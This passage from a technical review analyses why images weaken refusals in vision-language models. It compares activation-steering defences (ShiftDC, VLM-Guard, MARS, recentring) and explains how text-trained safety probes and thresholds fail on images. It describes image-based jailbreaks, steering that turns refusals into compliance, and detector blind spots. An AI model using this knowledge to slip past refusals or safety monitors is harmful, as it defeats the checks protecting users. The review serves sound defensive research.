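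Liu and colleagues then plotted the last prompt token's activation at the top layer along its first two principal components, the directions in which the plotted points vary most. In all three models, inputs with a picture were clearly separate from inputs without one. The researchers conclude that images push activations out of the region in which Vicuna learned to refuse. But every question in the plots was harmful, so they cannot show how this shift relates to harm.

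Their correction estimates the shift with a meaningless picture and takes it away:

corrected activation = h(question, picture) + α · [h(question) − h(question, meaningless picture)]

Here h is the last prompt token's activation at one layer, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The paper's final formula has a minus sign before the bracket, which would double the shift and is presumably a misprint. One version computes the bracket separately for each request. Another needs less computation because it uses a single vector for all requests, the first principal component of the brackets over a set of examples. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first. If the paper did so here, the single vector describes how the shift varies between requests and leaves out any shift common to all of them.

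Applying the correction at every layer reduced attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 61.53% to 3.15% with the per-request version and to 5.41% with the single vector. The per-request version also reduced accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 68.03% to 66.14%. Doubling the correction's strength to α = 2 damaged the model's answers.

Some of this success follows from the formula. When the request's picture is blank and the correction uses the same blank picture with α = 1, the formula returns h(question), the text-only activation. Even so, the image tokens stay in the sequence, and editing the last token's activations is enough to bring refusals back. Two related methods are recentring, which subtracts the average activation of neutral images before a probe scores an image, and the drift correction of Guo and colleagues.

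### VLM-Guard's blank-image test

*VLM-GUARD* (2025) adds the harmless questions missing from Liu and colleagues' plots. In its tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded to 100 harmful instructions, and the classifier LlamaGuard-7b judged the responses. The attack success rate was 15% with text alone and 34% with a blank picture. When the instructions were surrounded by jailbreak wording, adding the blank picture raised the rate only from 42% to 46%, presumably because the wording had already prevented many of the refusals that the picture would weaken.

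In a plot of the first two principal components, harmful and harmless "how to" questions were largely separate when given as text alone but overlapped when a blank image was added. The researchers conclude that the modality gap blurs the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

Their correction starts from text. They subtracted the activations of 64 harmless questions from those of 64 harmful ones and kept the few directions that account for most of the differences. If the rows of a matrix V hold these directions, then

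h′ = h − hVᵀV

projects the activation h onto the space at right angles to them. The stated purpose is to minimise the influence of the image. But the directions come from written questions and separate harmful from harmless, so on its own this step deletes information about harm and leaves most of the image's effect in place.

The final formula does the opposite. It first checks whether the activation has a positive score on the main direction, and if so it adds the component back with extra strength:

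h* = h + α · hVᵀV

This pushes requests that already score as harmful further towards refusal. Attack success fell from 34% to 6% with the blank picture, and from 72% to 6% on instructions that need both the picture and the text. Since the check opens only for positive scores, many of the requests that succeeded with a blank picture must still have scored above zero on a direction learned from text. This is only limited encouragement for text-trained probes, because the evaluation measured attack success and fluency but not how many harmless requests were refused, so a check that opened for every request would look just as good.

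### Zou and colleagues: the image makes harm look safe

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that the image shifts the activation towards the harmless side, so the model treats a harmful request as safe and answers it.

The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, with harmful and harmless requests. The harmful requests came from the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, and their harm was only in the picture, as in "How to make this product?" with a picture of a bomb. The harmless requests came from LLaVA's training data. In the text version of each request, a caption written by the model itself replaced the picture.

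A probe trained on the text versions was about 90% accurate on text in the middle layers and about 60% accurate on the versions with pictures. Nearly all its mistakes on the picture versions were harmful requests labelled safe. It gave that label to about 70% of the harmful picture requests and about 95% of the harmless ones.

The "safe" direction s, which is the reverse of the harmfulness direction, is the average activation of harmless text minus that of harmful text. The cosine between the modality shift and s was above 0.7 for requests that the model carried out and below 0.2 for requests that it refused. Blank pictures also gave a positive cosine.

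The resulting correlation between cosine and attack success was calculated from only four group averages, and two of the groups have success rates of 100% and 0% because Zou and colleagues defined them by whether the attack succeeded. Like other directions built from harmful and harmless text, s also mixes harm with refusal. An activation that moves along s may come from a request that looks harmless, or from a harmful one that the model is about to answer.

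Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along s. For a single request, let m be the activation with the picture minus the activation with the caption. Then

corrected activation = h(picture) − [(m · s) / (s · s)] · s

In the earlier two-number example, d was (2, 0) and the threshold was 4, so s = (−2, 0). Suppose the captioned request has the activation (3, 1) and the request with the photograph has (1.4, 5). Then m = (−1.6, 4), and its part along s is (−1.6, 0). Subtracting that part from (1.4, 5) gives (3, 5). This raises the harmfulness score from 2.8 to 6 and leaves the second number, which stands for what the photograph shows, unchanged.

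The corrected activation always has the same score along s as the captioned version, so ShiftDC depends on the caption. If the model describes the padlock photograph as "a man opening a shed", the score will stay low.

ShiftDC cut attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 69.3% to 39.7% for MM-SafetyBench requests written inside a picture. Replacing the picture with its caption gave 43.0%. Both reduced rates are still high because five of the benchmark's 13 topics are areas such as legal and financial advice, where LLaVA answers at least 82% of requests even as text. On illegal activity, ShiftDC cut the rate from 70.3% to 6.4%, compared with 10.2% for the text version. Scores on ordinary picture questions barely changed.

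ShiftDC worked best when it started in the middle layers and worst when it covered all 32. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the early layers have no clean harmfulness direction to correct along. Liu and colleagues' method does not need such a direction, and it worked best when it corrected every layer.

### Wei and colleagues: recognised but not refused

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) object to the requests used to support this account. Moving the harm into the picture also changes the text, so either change could have weakened the refusal. Some harms, such as fraud, are also hard to recognise in a picture. To avoid both problems, they kept the harm in the text and added pictures. On the HADES dataset, adding just a blank picture raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate by 28.13% (presumably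 percentage points).

They argue that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse, and that harmful requests it carries out put it in a third state, distinct from its states for harmless requests and refused ones. They tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, using 3,000 harmless requests with pictures and 7,290 harmful ones, split into those the model refused and those it carried out. They took all the activations from the last prompt token.

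In a principal-component plot of LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 19, the first component separated harmless from harmful requests, and the second separated refused requests from those the model carried out. In the full activation space, requests that the model carried out lay close to their own average in cosine distance, and the other two groups lay much further from it. Linear probes sorted activations into the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers of all three models.

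The probes show that the three groups differ, but not that the model recognises harm. A question about hacking contains different words from a question about a picnic photograph, and a classifier could rely on that difference even if the model no longer recognised hacking as harmful. Wei and colleagues also point out that many of the harmful answers contain safety warnings. However, their list of warning phrases includes not only "illegal" and "unethical" but also "please note that" and "it's important to note", which turn up in harmless answers too. A warning can also come late in an answer, after the model has processed its own harmful text, so it need not reflect the state from which the model started.

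Their evidence that the shift affects refusal is much stronger. They take 50 HADES requests that the model refused and 50 that it carried out, and define the jailbreak direction as the unit vector from the average activation of the first group to that of the second. Both groups are harmful, so this is close to Guo and colleagues' refusal direction with its sign reversed. For each new request, they measure how far adding the picture moves the activation along the jailbreak direction. If this component exceeds 0.2 of the length of the whole displacement, they subtract it.

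On HADES requests with a generated picture and lettering, subtracting the component along the jailbreak direction cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success from 84.9% to 12.4%. Subtracting an equally large component along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Adding the jailbreak direction to the model's activations on requests it had refused made 67.7% to 80.1% of them succeed, depending on the strength, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

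When Wei and colleagues estimated the direction from only one of HADES's five kinds of harm, it worked almost as well on the other four, and directions from two other datasets gave nearly the same results. This suggests that the direction doesn't simply encode topics that the model tends to answer.

They also re-ran the earlier corrections on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Correction | Attack success, HADES | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | ScienceQA accuracy | MME score (maximum 2,800) |
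|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 1754.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 74.5% | 48.7% | 45.2% | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 64.1% | 1573.0 |
| Wei and colleagues | 12.4% | 11.7% | 64.0% | 1754.9 |

The ScienceQA loss for Liu and colleagues' correction is far larger than the two points they reported themselves, possibly because researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The weak result on HADES, however, is plausibly due to the method itself, which removes the effect of a meaningless picture, whereas the HADES pictures are meaningful. When Wei and colleagues covered these pictures with varying amounts of noise, the clearer ones moved activations further along the jailbreak direction, and attacks using them succeeded more often. The total shift seems to come partly from the presence of any image and partly from what the image shows.

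ShiftDC's weak result on HADES fits the three-state account, because restoring the harmfulness score would do little if the image left the model's representation of harm mostly intact. But the account explains less well why the same method cut attack success on the same requests from 71.7% to 26.5% on ShareGPT4V-7B.

Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-type models with weak refusals, and the shift may not push every model towards compliance. Qwen3-VL-8B complied with only 2.4% of the HADES requests before any correction, and Li and colleagues found that a blank picture made a smaller Qwen3-VL model refuse more often.

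### What two-dimensional plots leave out

The VLM-Guard plot shows harmful and harmless questions overlapping when LLaVA-1.5-7B receives an image, while Wei and colleagues' plot of the same model shows them separated. The two plots use different questions and images, but they could disagree even if the activations were alike, because principal components depend on which points they are computed from.

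Suppose activations vary in three independent ways:

| What varies | How much | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an image | two equal groups, 10 apart | 25 |
| Topic | standard deviation of 3 | 9 |
| Harm | two equal groups, 4 apart, standard deviation of 0.5 within each | 4.25 |

A two-dimensional plot shows the presence of an image and the topic, and harmful and harmless requests overlap in it. Yet they are separated by 8 along the third direction, enough for an almost perfect AUROC. If the researcher plots only requests with images, the presence of an image no longer varies, and harm becomes the second component. VLM-Guard's plot includes questions with and without a blank image, while Wei and colleagues' plot includes only requests with images.

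Zou and colleagues made their plot with t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours close together but distorts larger distances. The line they draw between safe and unsafe text on the plot is not the boundary in the full space, so the side a point falls on is weak evidence of how the model represents it.

Plots can't explain the whole disagreement, because the probe results in the full space differ too. Zou and colleagues' probe, trained on requests with pictures, was only about 65% accurate, while Wei and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect at a harder, three-way task on the same model. Wei and colleagues had far more examples, and their harmful requests were explicit in the text, which makes them much easier to classify. Their probes could also have used lettering as a clue, because two thirds of their harmful requests had lettering in the picture, while their harmless requests were ordinary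 LLaVA training examples. Zou and colleagues prevented this by making lettered versions of their harmless requests too.

### Telling the accounts apart

Both accounts allow an image to move the activation from refusing towards answering. They differ on whether the harmfulness score falls as well. To find out, a researcher needs a harmfulness direction that does not double as a refusal direction, which means including harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. Then the same written request, with and without a blank picture, should give the following scores:

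| Request | Harmfulness score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, refused | high | high |
| Harmless text, answered | low | low |
| Harmful text and blank picture, answered, if harm looks safe | low | low |
| Harmful text and blank picture, answered, if there is a third state | high | low |

If a harmful photograph replaced the blank picture, the harmfulness score could also be low because the model had not recognised what the photograph showed.

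Asking the model directly, as Zhao and colleagues did with text, would be a useful second check. Zou and colleagues tried a version of this. They asked each model whether the request was harmful, and the models answered less accurately for requests with pictures than for text. But the harm in those requests was only in the picture, so the models may have failed to recognise it. Asking the same question about an explicitly harmful text with a blank picture would be a fairer test.

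Each account may be right about the requests its supporters studied. With Wei and colleagues' correction, LLaVA-1.5-7B still carried out 35.3% of HADES requests whose harm was only in the picture, compared with 12.4% when the text was explicit. That would fit a model that sometimes misses the harm in a picture, a failure that correcting for refusal could not fix. The remaining compliance was much lower in the other two models, at 9.2% for ShareGPT4V-7B and 3.6% for InternVL-Chat-19B.

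## Why a threshold set on text misjudges images

Only movement along the probe's direction d changes a score, so a small modality shift along d can push every photograph over the threshold, while a large shift perpendicular to d leaves every score unchanged.

### The terms of a score

Suppose a researcher has harmful and harmless written prompts, and also harmful and harmless photographs, such as the gloved hand with bolt cutters and the same hand turning a key in the padlock. Their scores can be written as

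text score = b + y · g + noise

image score = b + m + y · g′ + noise

Here y is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one, and b is the average score of harmless text. The shared shift m is the difference between the average scores of harmless images and harmless text. The harm signal is g in text and g′ in images, and the noise covers everything else that varies from one input to the next. Let v be the vector from the average activation of the harmless photographs to that of the harmful ones. Then

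g′ = d · v = |d| · |v| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and d.

These terms can make the threshold misjudge images in three ways. If m is not zero, all image scores shift up or down together. If v is shorter than the corresponding text vector, harm adds less to the score. If v is as long as the text vector but points in a very different direction, cos θ is small and most of the harm signal doesn't affect the score. Noisier image scores would have the same effect as a smaller g′, because only the ratio of signal to noise matters.

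In this example, the noise in the probe's scores has a standard deviation of 1. Harmless text scores 0 on average, harmful text scores 4, and the threshold is 2. Harmful images score only 1.2 higher on average than harmless images.

| Input | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Harmless flagged | Harmful flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 4 | 2% | 98% | 0.998 |
| Images, shift +3 | 3 | 4.2 | 84% | 99% | 0.80 |
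| Images, shift −3 | −3 | −1.8 | almost none | 0.007% | 0.80 |
| Images, exactly recentred | 0 | 1.2 | 2% | 21% | 0.80 |
| Recentred, threshold 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 27% | 73% | 0.80 |

With a shift of +3, the text probe flags 99% of harmful images but also 84% of harmless ones, so a researcher who tested only harmful images would wrongly conclude that the probe works on images. With a shift of −3, the probe misses almost every harmful image.

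With exact recentring, the probe's false alarm rate returns to 2%, but it catches only 21% of harmful images. For a linear probe, recentring is the same as moving the threshold, because d · (h − c) exceeds τ exactly when d · h exceeds τ + d · c. Recentring cannot change the order of the image scores, so AUROC stays at 0.80. The last row shows the best balance any threshold can achieve here, misclassifying 27% of each group.

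The shift leaves AUROC unchanged only if every test input is an image. With equal numbers of text and image inputs, AUROC in the example is 0.89 with a shift of +3, 0.73 with a shift of −3, and 0.90 after recentring. An AUROC from a mixed test set therefore reflects both the shift and the loss of signal.

The scores also cannot show why the harm signal is only 1.2. The vector v might point along d but be only 30% as long as it is in text, or it might be as long as it is in text but lie 72.5 degrees away from d. Training a second probe on images would distinguish the two cases. If the noise is equally large in every direction, the new probe would reach an AUROC of 0.80 in the first case and 0.998 in the second.

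### Is the shift really shared?

Recentring subtracts the same vector from every image's activation, so it works only to the extent that images shift activations in the same way. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) measured how a harmless image and a jailbreak image each shifted the activation of the same prompt, in five models at three layers each. The average shifts for the two kinds of image pointed in similar directions in all 15 combinations of model and layer, with cosines of at least 0.75. In LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16, the cosine was 0.949.

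The displacements of individual prompts were less uniform. In that layer of LLaVA, the cosine between one prompt's displacement and the average displacement was about 0.68, so roughly half of a typical displacement's squared length lay outside the shared direction. Recentring does not remove that part, and any of it that lies along d adds noise to the scores.

In the same layer, jailbreak images moved activations further along the shared direction than harmless images did. That would make m and g′ interact. If the shared direction lowers harmfulness scores, and harmless images lose 3 points while harmful ones lose 3.5, the difference between their scores shrinks by half a point. Subtracting the average of neutral images would not restore that half point.

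The shift also has a sizeable component along a refusal direction that Yin and colleagues computed from text. The cosine between the two ranged from 0.17 to 0.65 across all 15 combinations, always with the same sign, and averaged at least 15 times what random vectors would give. So m is unlikely to be zero in these models. But the shift differs between models. The shifts of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were nearly orthogonal, so a vector estimated on one cannot be used to recentre the other.

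### A text refusal direction applied to pictures

The most detailed test of recentring comes from D'Incà and colleagues. They computed their refusal direction from text alone, with up to 100 refused and 100 answered prompts. They then asked the model to caption harmful and harmless images from the ViSU dataset, and tried to make it refuse the harmful ones by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs:

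steered activation = h + α · (h · u) · u

Here u is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the component of the activation along u doubles. This moves the activation further in whichever direction it already points, towards refusal or acceptance.

At most layers of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL 3.5 8B, steering made the models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones, so the text direction carries some information about harm in images. Refusals of harmful images peaked at layer 31 in Gemma, 16 in Qwen and 19 in InternVL, but steering at these layers could also make the models refuse harmless images. The worst case across all layers was layer 10 of Gemma, where steering raised the refusal rate for harmless images from 0.1% to 96.4%.

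D'Incà and colleagues explain this by looking at the unsteered activations. Both harmful and harmless images had a strong positive component along the refusal direction, so steering pushed both towards refusal. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3. To measure how well the direction distinguishes the two groups, they defined a separation score:

separation score = average cos(h, u) over harmful images − average cos(h, u) over harmless images

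The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and slightly higher in the other two models. After recentring, it rose across layers in all three.

This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the separation score uses cosines and does not divide by the spread within each group. Suppose u is (1, 0, 0), and the second number is large for every image:

| | Harmless image | Harmful image | Difference along u | Difference in cosine |
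|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recentring | (3, 20, 3) | (4.2, 20, 3) | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| After subtracting (3, 20, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | (1.2, 0, 3) | 1.2 | 0.37 |

Recentring multiplies the difference in cosine by more than six, because it removes the large shared component that made both vectors long. The two images are still 1.2 apart along u, so a linear probe would rank them as before. Comparing AUROC before and after recentring would show whether the text direction ranks images any better.

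### Recentring with coloured squares

D'Incà and colleagues recentre activations using images of random plain colours, which have no harmful or harmless content and need no safety labels. They average the activations of 128 such images at a layer and subtract this average from the activation of each new input. As few as eight images gave nearly the same results.

Their full method, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), adds a gate and a rule for the strength. If the score, which is the recentred activation's component along u, is positive, the gate opens and the method adds a push of length R along u. R is the distance from the recentred activation to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused prompts and one for accepted prompts. The push depends only on the sign of the score, not its size, so a harmless photograph that scores just above zero gets as long a push as a harmful one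 with the same R.

The gate therefore works like a probe whose threshold is the average score of a plain coloured image. If harmless photographs scored the same as plain coloured images on average, the gate would open for about half of them. MARS made the models refuse far fewer than half, so either most harmless photographs score below plain coloured images or the push often fails to cause a refusal.

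The method also chooses its own layer, using text and the coloured images only. It adds up three scores, each rescaled to the same range across layers:

- **Consistency.** The cosine between the refusal direction and a second one computed from different prompts.
- **Separability.** How accurately the distance to the two text averages sorts new harmful and harmless prompts.
- **Margin.** How far harmless prompts score below the midpoint between the two averages.

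This method picked layers between 22 and 26 in all five models tested, including layer 26 for Gemma 3, well away from layer 10. Steering Gemma 3 at every layer instead cut its refusals of harmful images to 0.8% and lowered its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with pictures, from 26.5% to 17.4%.

The next table shows how often each model refused to caption ViSU images. The three figures in each cell are for the unmodified model, MARS without recentring, and full MARS.

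| Model | Harmless images refused | Harmful images refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy, unmodified and full MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1%, 4.0%, 1.3% | 18.2%, 26.4%, 43.3% | 26.5%, 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1%, 99.2%, 7.3% | 0.2%, 97.1%, 68.1% | 34.8%, 34.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5%, 63.9%, 10.3% | 11.2%, 72.8%, 70.4% | 36.5%, 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1%, 14.8%, 2.2% | 14.2%, 97.9%, 78.5% | 39.3%, 39.3% |
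| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1%, 5.3%, 0.6% | 22.9%, 66.4%, 51.1% | 35.6%, 24.5% |

Without recentring, Molmo2 refuses nearly everything, like the worked example with a shift of +3. Recentring cuts its refusals of harmless images by 92 points and of harmful ones by 29. The result is less favourable in Qwen3-VL, where recentring cuts refusals of harmless images by 13 points and of harmful ones by 19. Raising the threshold would also reduce both kinds of refusal. After recentring, Gemma 3 refuses fewer harmless images and more harmful ones, which a moved threshold alone cannot explain. Recentring also changes the length of the push, which may account for the difference.

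On HADES, D'Incà and colleagues replaced the explicitly harmful question with a neutral request to explain the activity in the picture. Every model then refused less often, with Gemma 3's refusal rate falling from 85.7% to 17.9%. MARS raised Gemma 3's rate to 59.2% and those of the other four models to about 88% or more. It also raised the range of refusal rates across models from 24–46% to 33–85% on MM-SafetyBench, and from 5–29% to 12–88% on a set of harmful videos with harmless questions, where InternVL 3.5 still refused only 11.9%. These rates come from matching phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they can miss refusals worded differently.

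Even LLaVA-1.5-13B gained about 30 points on HADES and ViSU, although it refuses so few written requests that D'Incà and colleagues had only 33 refused prompts to compute its direction from. With SASA, a competing method that trains a classifier on labelled image data, Gemma 3 refused 90.0% of harmful images, more than with MARS, but it also refused 71.1% of harmless ones.

The main drawback is in Qwen3.5, which lost almost a third of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro and a quarter on the related MMMU benchmark. D'Incà and colleagues understate this by calling it modest over-refusal. Recentring did not cause the loss, because accuracy was about as low without it.

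### Harmful images do not always score low

An image can make a harmful request look harmless in some models but not in others. Zou and colleagues found a shift towards "safe" in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, whereas D'Incà and colleagues found that images of both kinds point towards refusal in Gemma 3 and Molmo2.

The pattern that Zou and colleagues found, with about 70% of harmful and 95% of harmless picture requests labelled safe, does not need much of a shift. In the worked example with exact recentring, the probe labels 79% of harmful images and 98% of harmless ones safe, simply because the harm signal is too weak to reach the threshold. Their figures allow a rough estimate of both terms, assuming normal scores with equal spread and a text probe that is 90% accurate on each group:

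| | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, above the harmless mean | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| Harmful mean, above the harmless mean | 2.56 | 1.12 |

The shift is then only about −0.36 standard deviations, while the harm signal falls by more than half. Undoing the shift alone would raise detection of harmful picture requests from 30% to about 44%, while restoring the signal alone would raise it to about 82%. The shift is in the direction that Zou and colleagues claim, but it explains fewer of the misses than the weaker signal does.

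The evidence for an upward shift also has a weakness, because D'Incà and colleagues measure scores from zero rather than from the text threshold. An image with a positive score may still fall on the harmless side of that threshold, just as harmless prompts in the earlier two-number example scored 2 against a threshold of 4. The over-refusal without recentring shows that a gate for images should not open at zero. Whether the same images would exceed a threshold fitted to text depends on how their scores compare with the text scores. Despite the high scores, all five unmodified models refused at most 0.5% of the harmless images.

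Refusal rates, too, rise with an image in some models and fall in others. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, an irrelevant image made four hosted models refuse more often, while Pixtral-12B's refusal rate fell by 33 percentage points. Hosting alone does not explain the difference, because the open model Qwen3-VL-8B refused more often on the same serving set-up as Pixtral. A correction that always raises scores would help some of these models and make others refuse harmless requests. The size and sign of the shift have to be measured on each model.

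### Thresholds also fail from one text dataset to another

Part of this problem also occurs when a threshold set on one text domain is used on another. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a direction and a threshold on each of 20 text domains and tested them on the other 19. The directions transferred well, with an average AUROC of 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. But a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% elsewhere, and 26–31% in the worst twentieth of cases. Those cases look like the first fault alone, in which the scores shift but their ranking stays intact.

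Changing the model can also make an existing threshold inaccurate. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained a probe on a clean model and applied it unchanged after an attack that fine-tuned the model on a few examples. Across 72 combinations, AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995, but accuracy at the old threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of them. Accuracy was lower when the scores had moved further. Resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts gave accuracies from 45% to 97%.

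Real users' prompts can shift scores too. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for 5% false alarms on curated instructions, then scored harmless prompts from a public chatbot. A linear probe's false-alarm rate rose to 12–20% across four text-only models. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts reduced the false alarms, but average detection over 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71% in Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% in Vicuna, so the earlier detection rates had depended partly on a threshold that was too low.

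Their results also show the limits of the worked example, which assumes normally distributed scores. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on a jailbreak that appends a meaningless suffix to the request. If the scores were normal with equal spread, it would catch about 72% of these attacks at 5% false alarms, but it caught 11%. The attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold, so allowing 7.6% false alarms instead of 5.4% raised detection to 100%. An image probe with a good AUROC could fail in the same way.

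### Rotation and threshold failure are different problems

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one distilled from a reasoning model and one tuned to follow instructions. The harm direction, which runs from safe to unsafe prompts, had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. Yet AUROC on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

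The formula for g′ explains why, since a rotation of 35 degrees leaves cos 35° = 82% of the harm signal. In the worked example, this would reduce the signal from 4 to 3.28, AUROC from 0.998 to 0.99, and detection at the old threshold from 98% to 90%. On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88–98% of the available separation, slightly more than the predicted 82–86%. Rotation alone would reduce AUROC to 0.80 only at the 72.5 degrees calculated earlier, about twice the largest rotation he measured.

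In the same paper, the threshold failed when the dataset changed but the model did not. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. If the spread of scores was the same, the OR-Bench prompts scored about two standard deviations lower on average. AUROC also fell, from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench, so moving the threshold would not have been enough. This failure resembles what happens with images more than the rotation does, because both the scores and the ranking changed.

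A similar failure can occur even when the probe is trained on images rather than text. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the average of the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, and moved them between two image safety benchmarks. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on one benchmark produced false alarm rates of 55–80% on the other. When the benchmarks were swapped, the rates were 2–14%.

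Resetting the threshold on harmless images from the new benchmark brought false alarms back to about 5%, though Zhang and colleagues set and tested it on the same images. The probes then caught only 6–14% of harmful images, compared with 34–89% for probes trained on the new benchmark. Even a threshold chosen with the test labels caught at most 15%. AUROC was 0.48–0.67, close to chance, so the probes had mostly lost the ability to rank harmful images above harmless ones.

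Harmless images are still useful because they show how far to move the threshold. Plain coloured squares can only be used to estimate the average shift, and setting a false-alarm rate also requires knowing how widely scores vary among ordinary photographs. Some evaluations already set separate thresholds for text and images. *SALLIE* (2026), for example, chooses a layer and a threshold for each modality for most of the detectors it compares. With a harm signal as weak as 1.2, however, even a correctly set threshold would miss about two thirds of harmful images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

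## Weaker separation of harmful inputs along the text direction

Moving the threshold cannot help when harmful content raises an image's score too little. Guo and colleagues argue that the modality shift itself causes this weak separation. In their account, the further an image pushes the last prompt token's activation from the text region, the worse a refusal direction derived from text separates the requests a model refuses from those it carries out. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, three open models that take text, images, audio and video.

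### A refusal axis and a shift axis

The refusal direction r comes from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful written instructions. Guo and colleagues ran each model on all 520 and, at every layer, subtracted the average last-token activation of the instructions it answered from the average for those it refused. They don't report how many instructions each model answered. Safety-trained models usually refuse most of AdvBench, so the answered group may be small, and its average would then depend heavily on which few instructions the model answered.

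The modality shift comes from Omni-SafetyBench, which presents 972 harmful instructions in 24 formats, among them images, audio, video and combinations of these. For 472 of the instructions, Guo and colleagues compared the written version with the same instruction in the other formats:

g_raw = average of [activation for the other format − activation for the text]

This average covers every format, so it mixes the effect of a picture with the effect of a recording. They then removed the part that lies along r:

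g = g_raw − [(g_raw · r) / (r · r)] · r

If r is (2, 0) and g_raw is (−1, 5), the removed part is (−1, 0) and g is (0, 5). The removed part raises or lowers all image scores together. ShiftDC subtracts that part of the shift and leaves the rest, while Guo and colleagues keep only the rest, which is g. Since g is at right angles to r, moving an activation along g cannot change its refusal score at that layer. Guo and colleagues claim that inputs far along g are still harder to separate along r.

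### Separation within a window of the shift

Each harmful input now has two coordinates, h · r for refusal and h · g for the shift. Guo and colleagues slide a window along the shift coordinate, take the inputs inside it, and measure how well their refusal scores sort the refused ones from the answered ones. They use the silhouette coefficient, which clustering researchers use to check whether groups are distinct. For one input, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the other group. Then

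silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Guo and colleagues define conditional refusal separability as the average silhouette of the requests in a window. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the refused and answered requests overlap. Suppose a window holds two refused requests scoring 6 and 8 and two answered requests scoring 1 and 3. The request at 6 is 2 away from the other refused request and on average 4 away from the answered ones, so its silhouette is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The average over all four requests is 0.58. If the refused requests scored 3 and 8 and the answered ones 1 and 6, the average would be −0.3.

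In all three models, separability fell and attack success rose as the window moved further along the shift. In the MiniCPM-o plot, image-only inputs lay furthest along the shift.

This pattern alone does not show that the shift causes the loss of separation. Each input format has its own range of the shift coordinate, whether or not the model refuses the input, so moving the window mostly means switching formats. Formats also differ in how legible the request is and how much safety training covered them, and either difference could make the two groups harder to separate. In addition, the curves come from the same 472 instructions used to produce g, and Guo and colleagues chose the window width and layer separately for each model.

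A silhouette would also be the same whether a model's answered images scored above or below its refused ones. To check that the direction still points the right way, Guo and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each format. The directions were closely aligned, most of all at the final layer. In terms of the score decomposition, this would mean that images shorten the signal rather than rotate it. The alignment at the final layer is weak evidence, though, because the activation there is used to predict the first word of the answer, and refusals tend to open with the same few words whether the request was text or an image.

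### Subtracting the shift

An intervention is better evidence than the curves. Guo and colleagues subtracted the shift from the activations at every layer while the model read the prompt, and left the model alone once it began to answer:

h′ = h − λ · g

Attack success generally fell in all three models as the strength λ increased. In Qwen3-Omni, refused and answered requests also moved further apart along r, and the activations moved back towards the text region. Accuracy on ordinary tasks sometimes improved at small values of λ, but large values reduced it. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model handling the input more like text.

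They conclude that the improvement does not come directly from adding refusal, because g has no component along r. This argument holds within one layer but not across layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a correction subtracted at one layer carries over to later layers. The refusal direction also differs from layer to layer. If it turned by 10 degrees between two layers, up to 17% of the length of the subtracted vector could fall along the new direction, and the refusal score would change without any further computation by the model. The paper compares the method with adding the refusal direction directly and with ShiftDC, but not with subtracting a random vector of the same length, a control that Wei and colleagues used for their jailbreak direction.

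### Refusal returns in later layers

To see where the refusals come from, Guo and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once unmodified and once with a small subtraction (λ = 0.1) at the earlier layers. They then measured how far the subtraction had moved the activation along r at a later layer:

recovery score = (h with subtraction − h without) · r / |r|

In the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, harmful requests moved increasingly towards refusal. Those that the model had originally answered moved more than those it had refused, and harmless requests moved much less.

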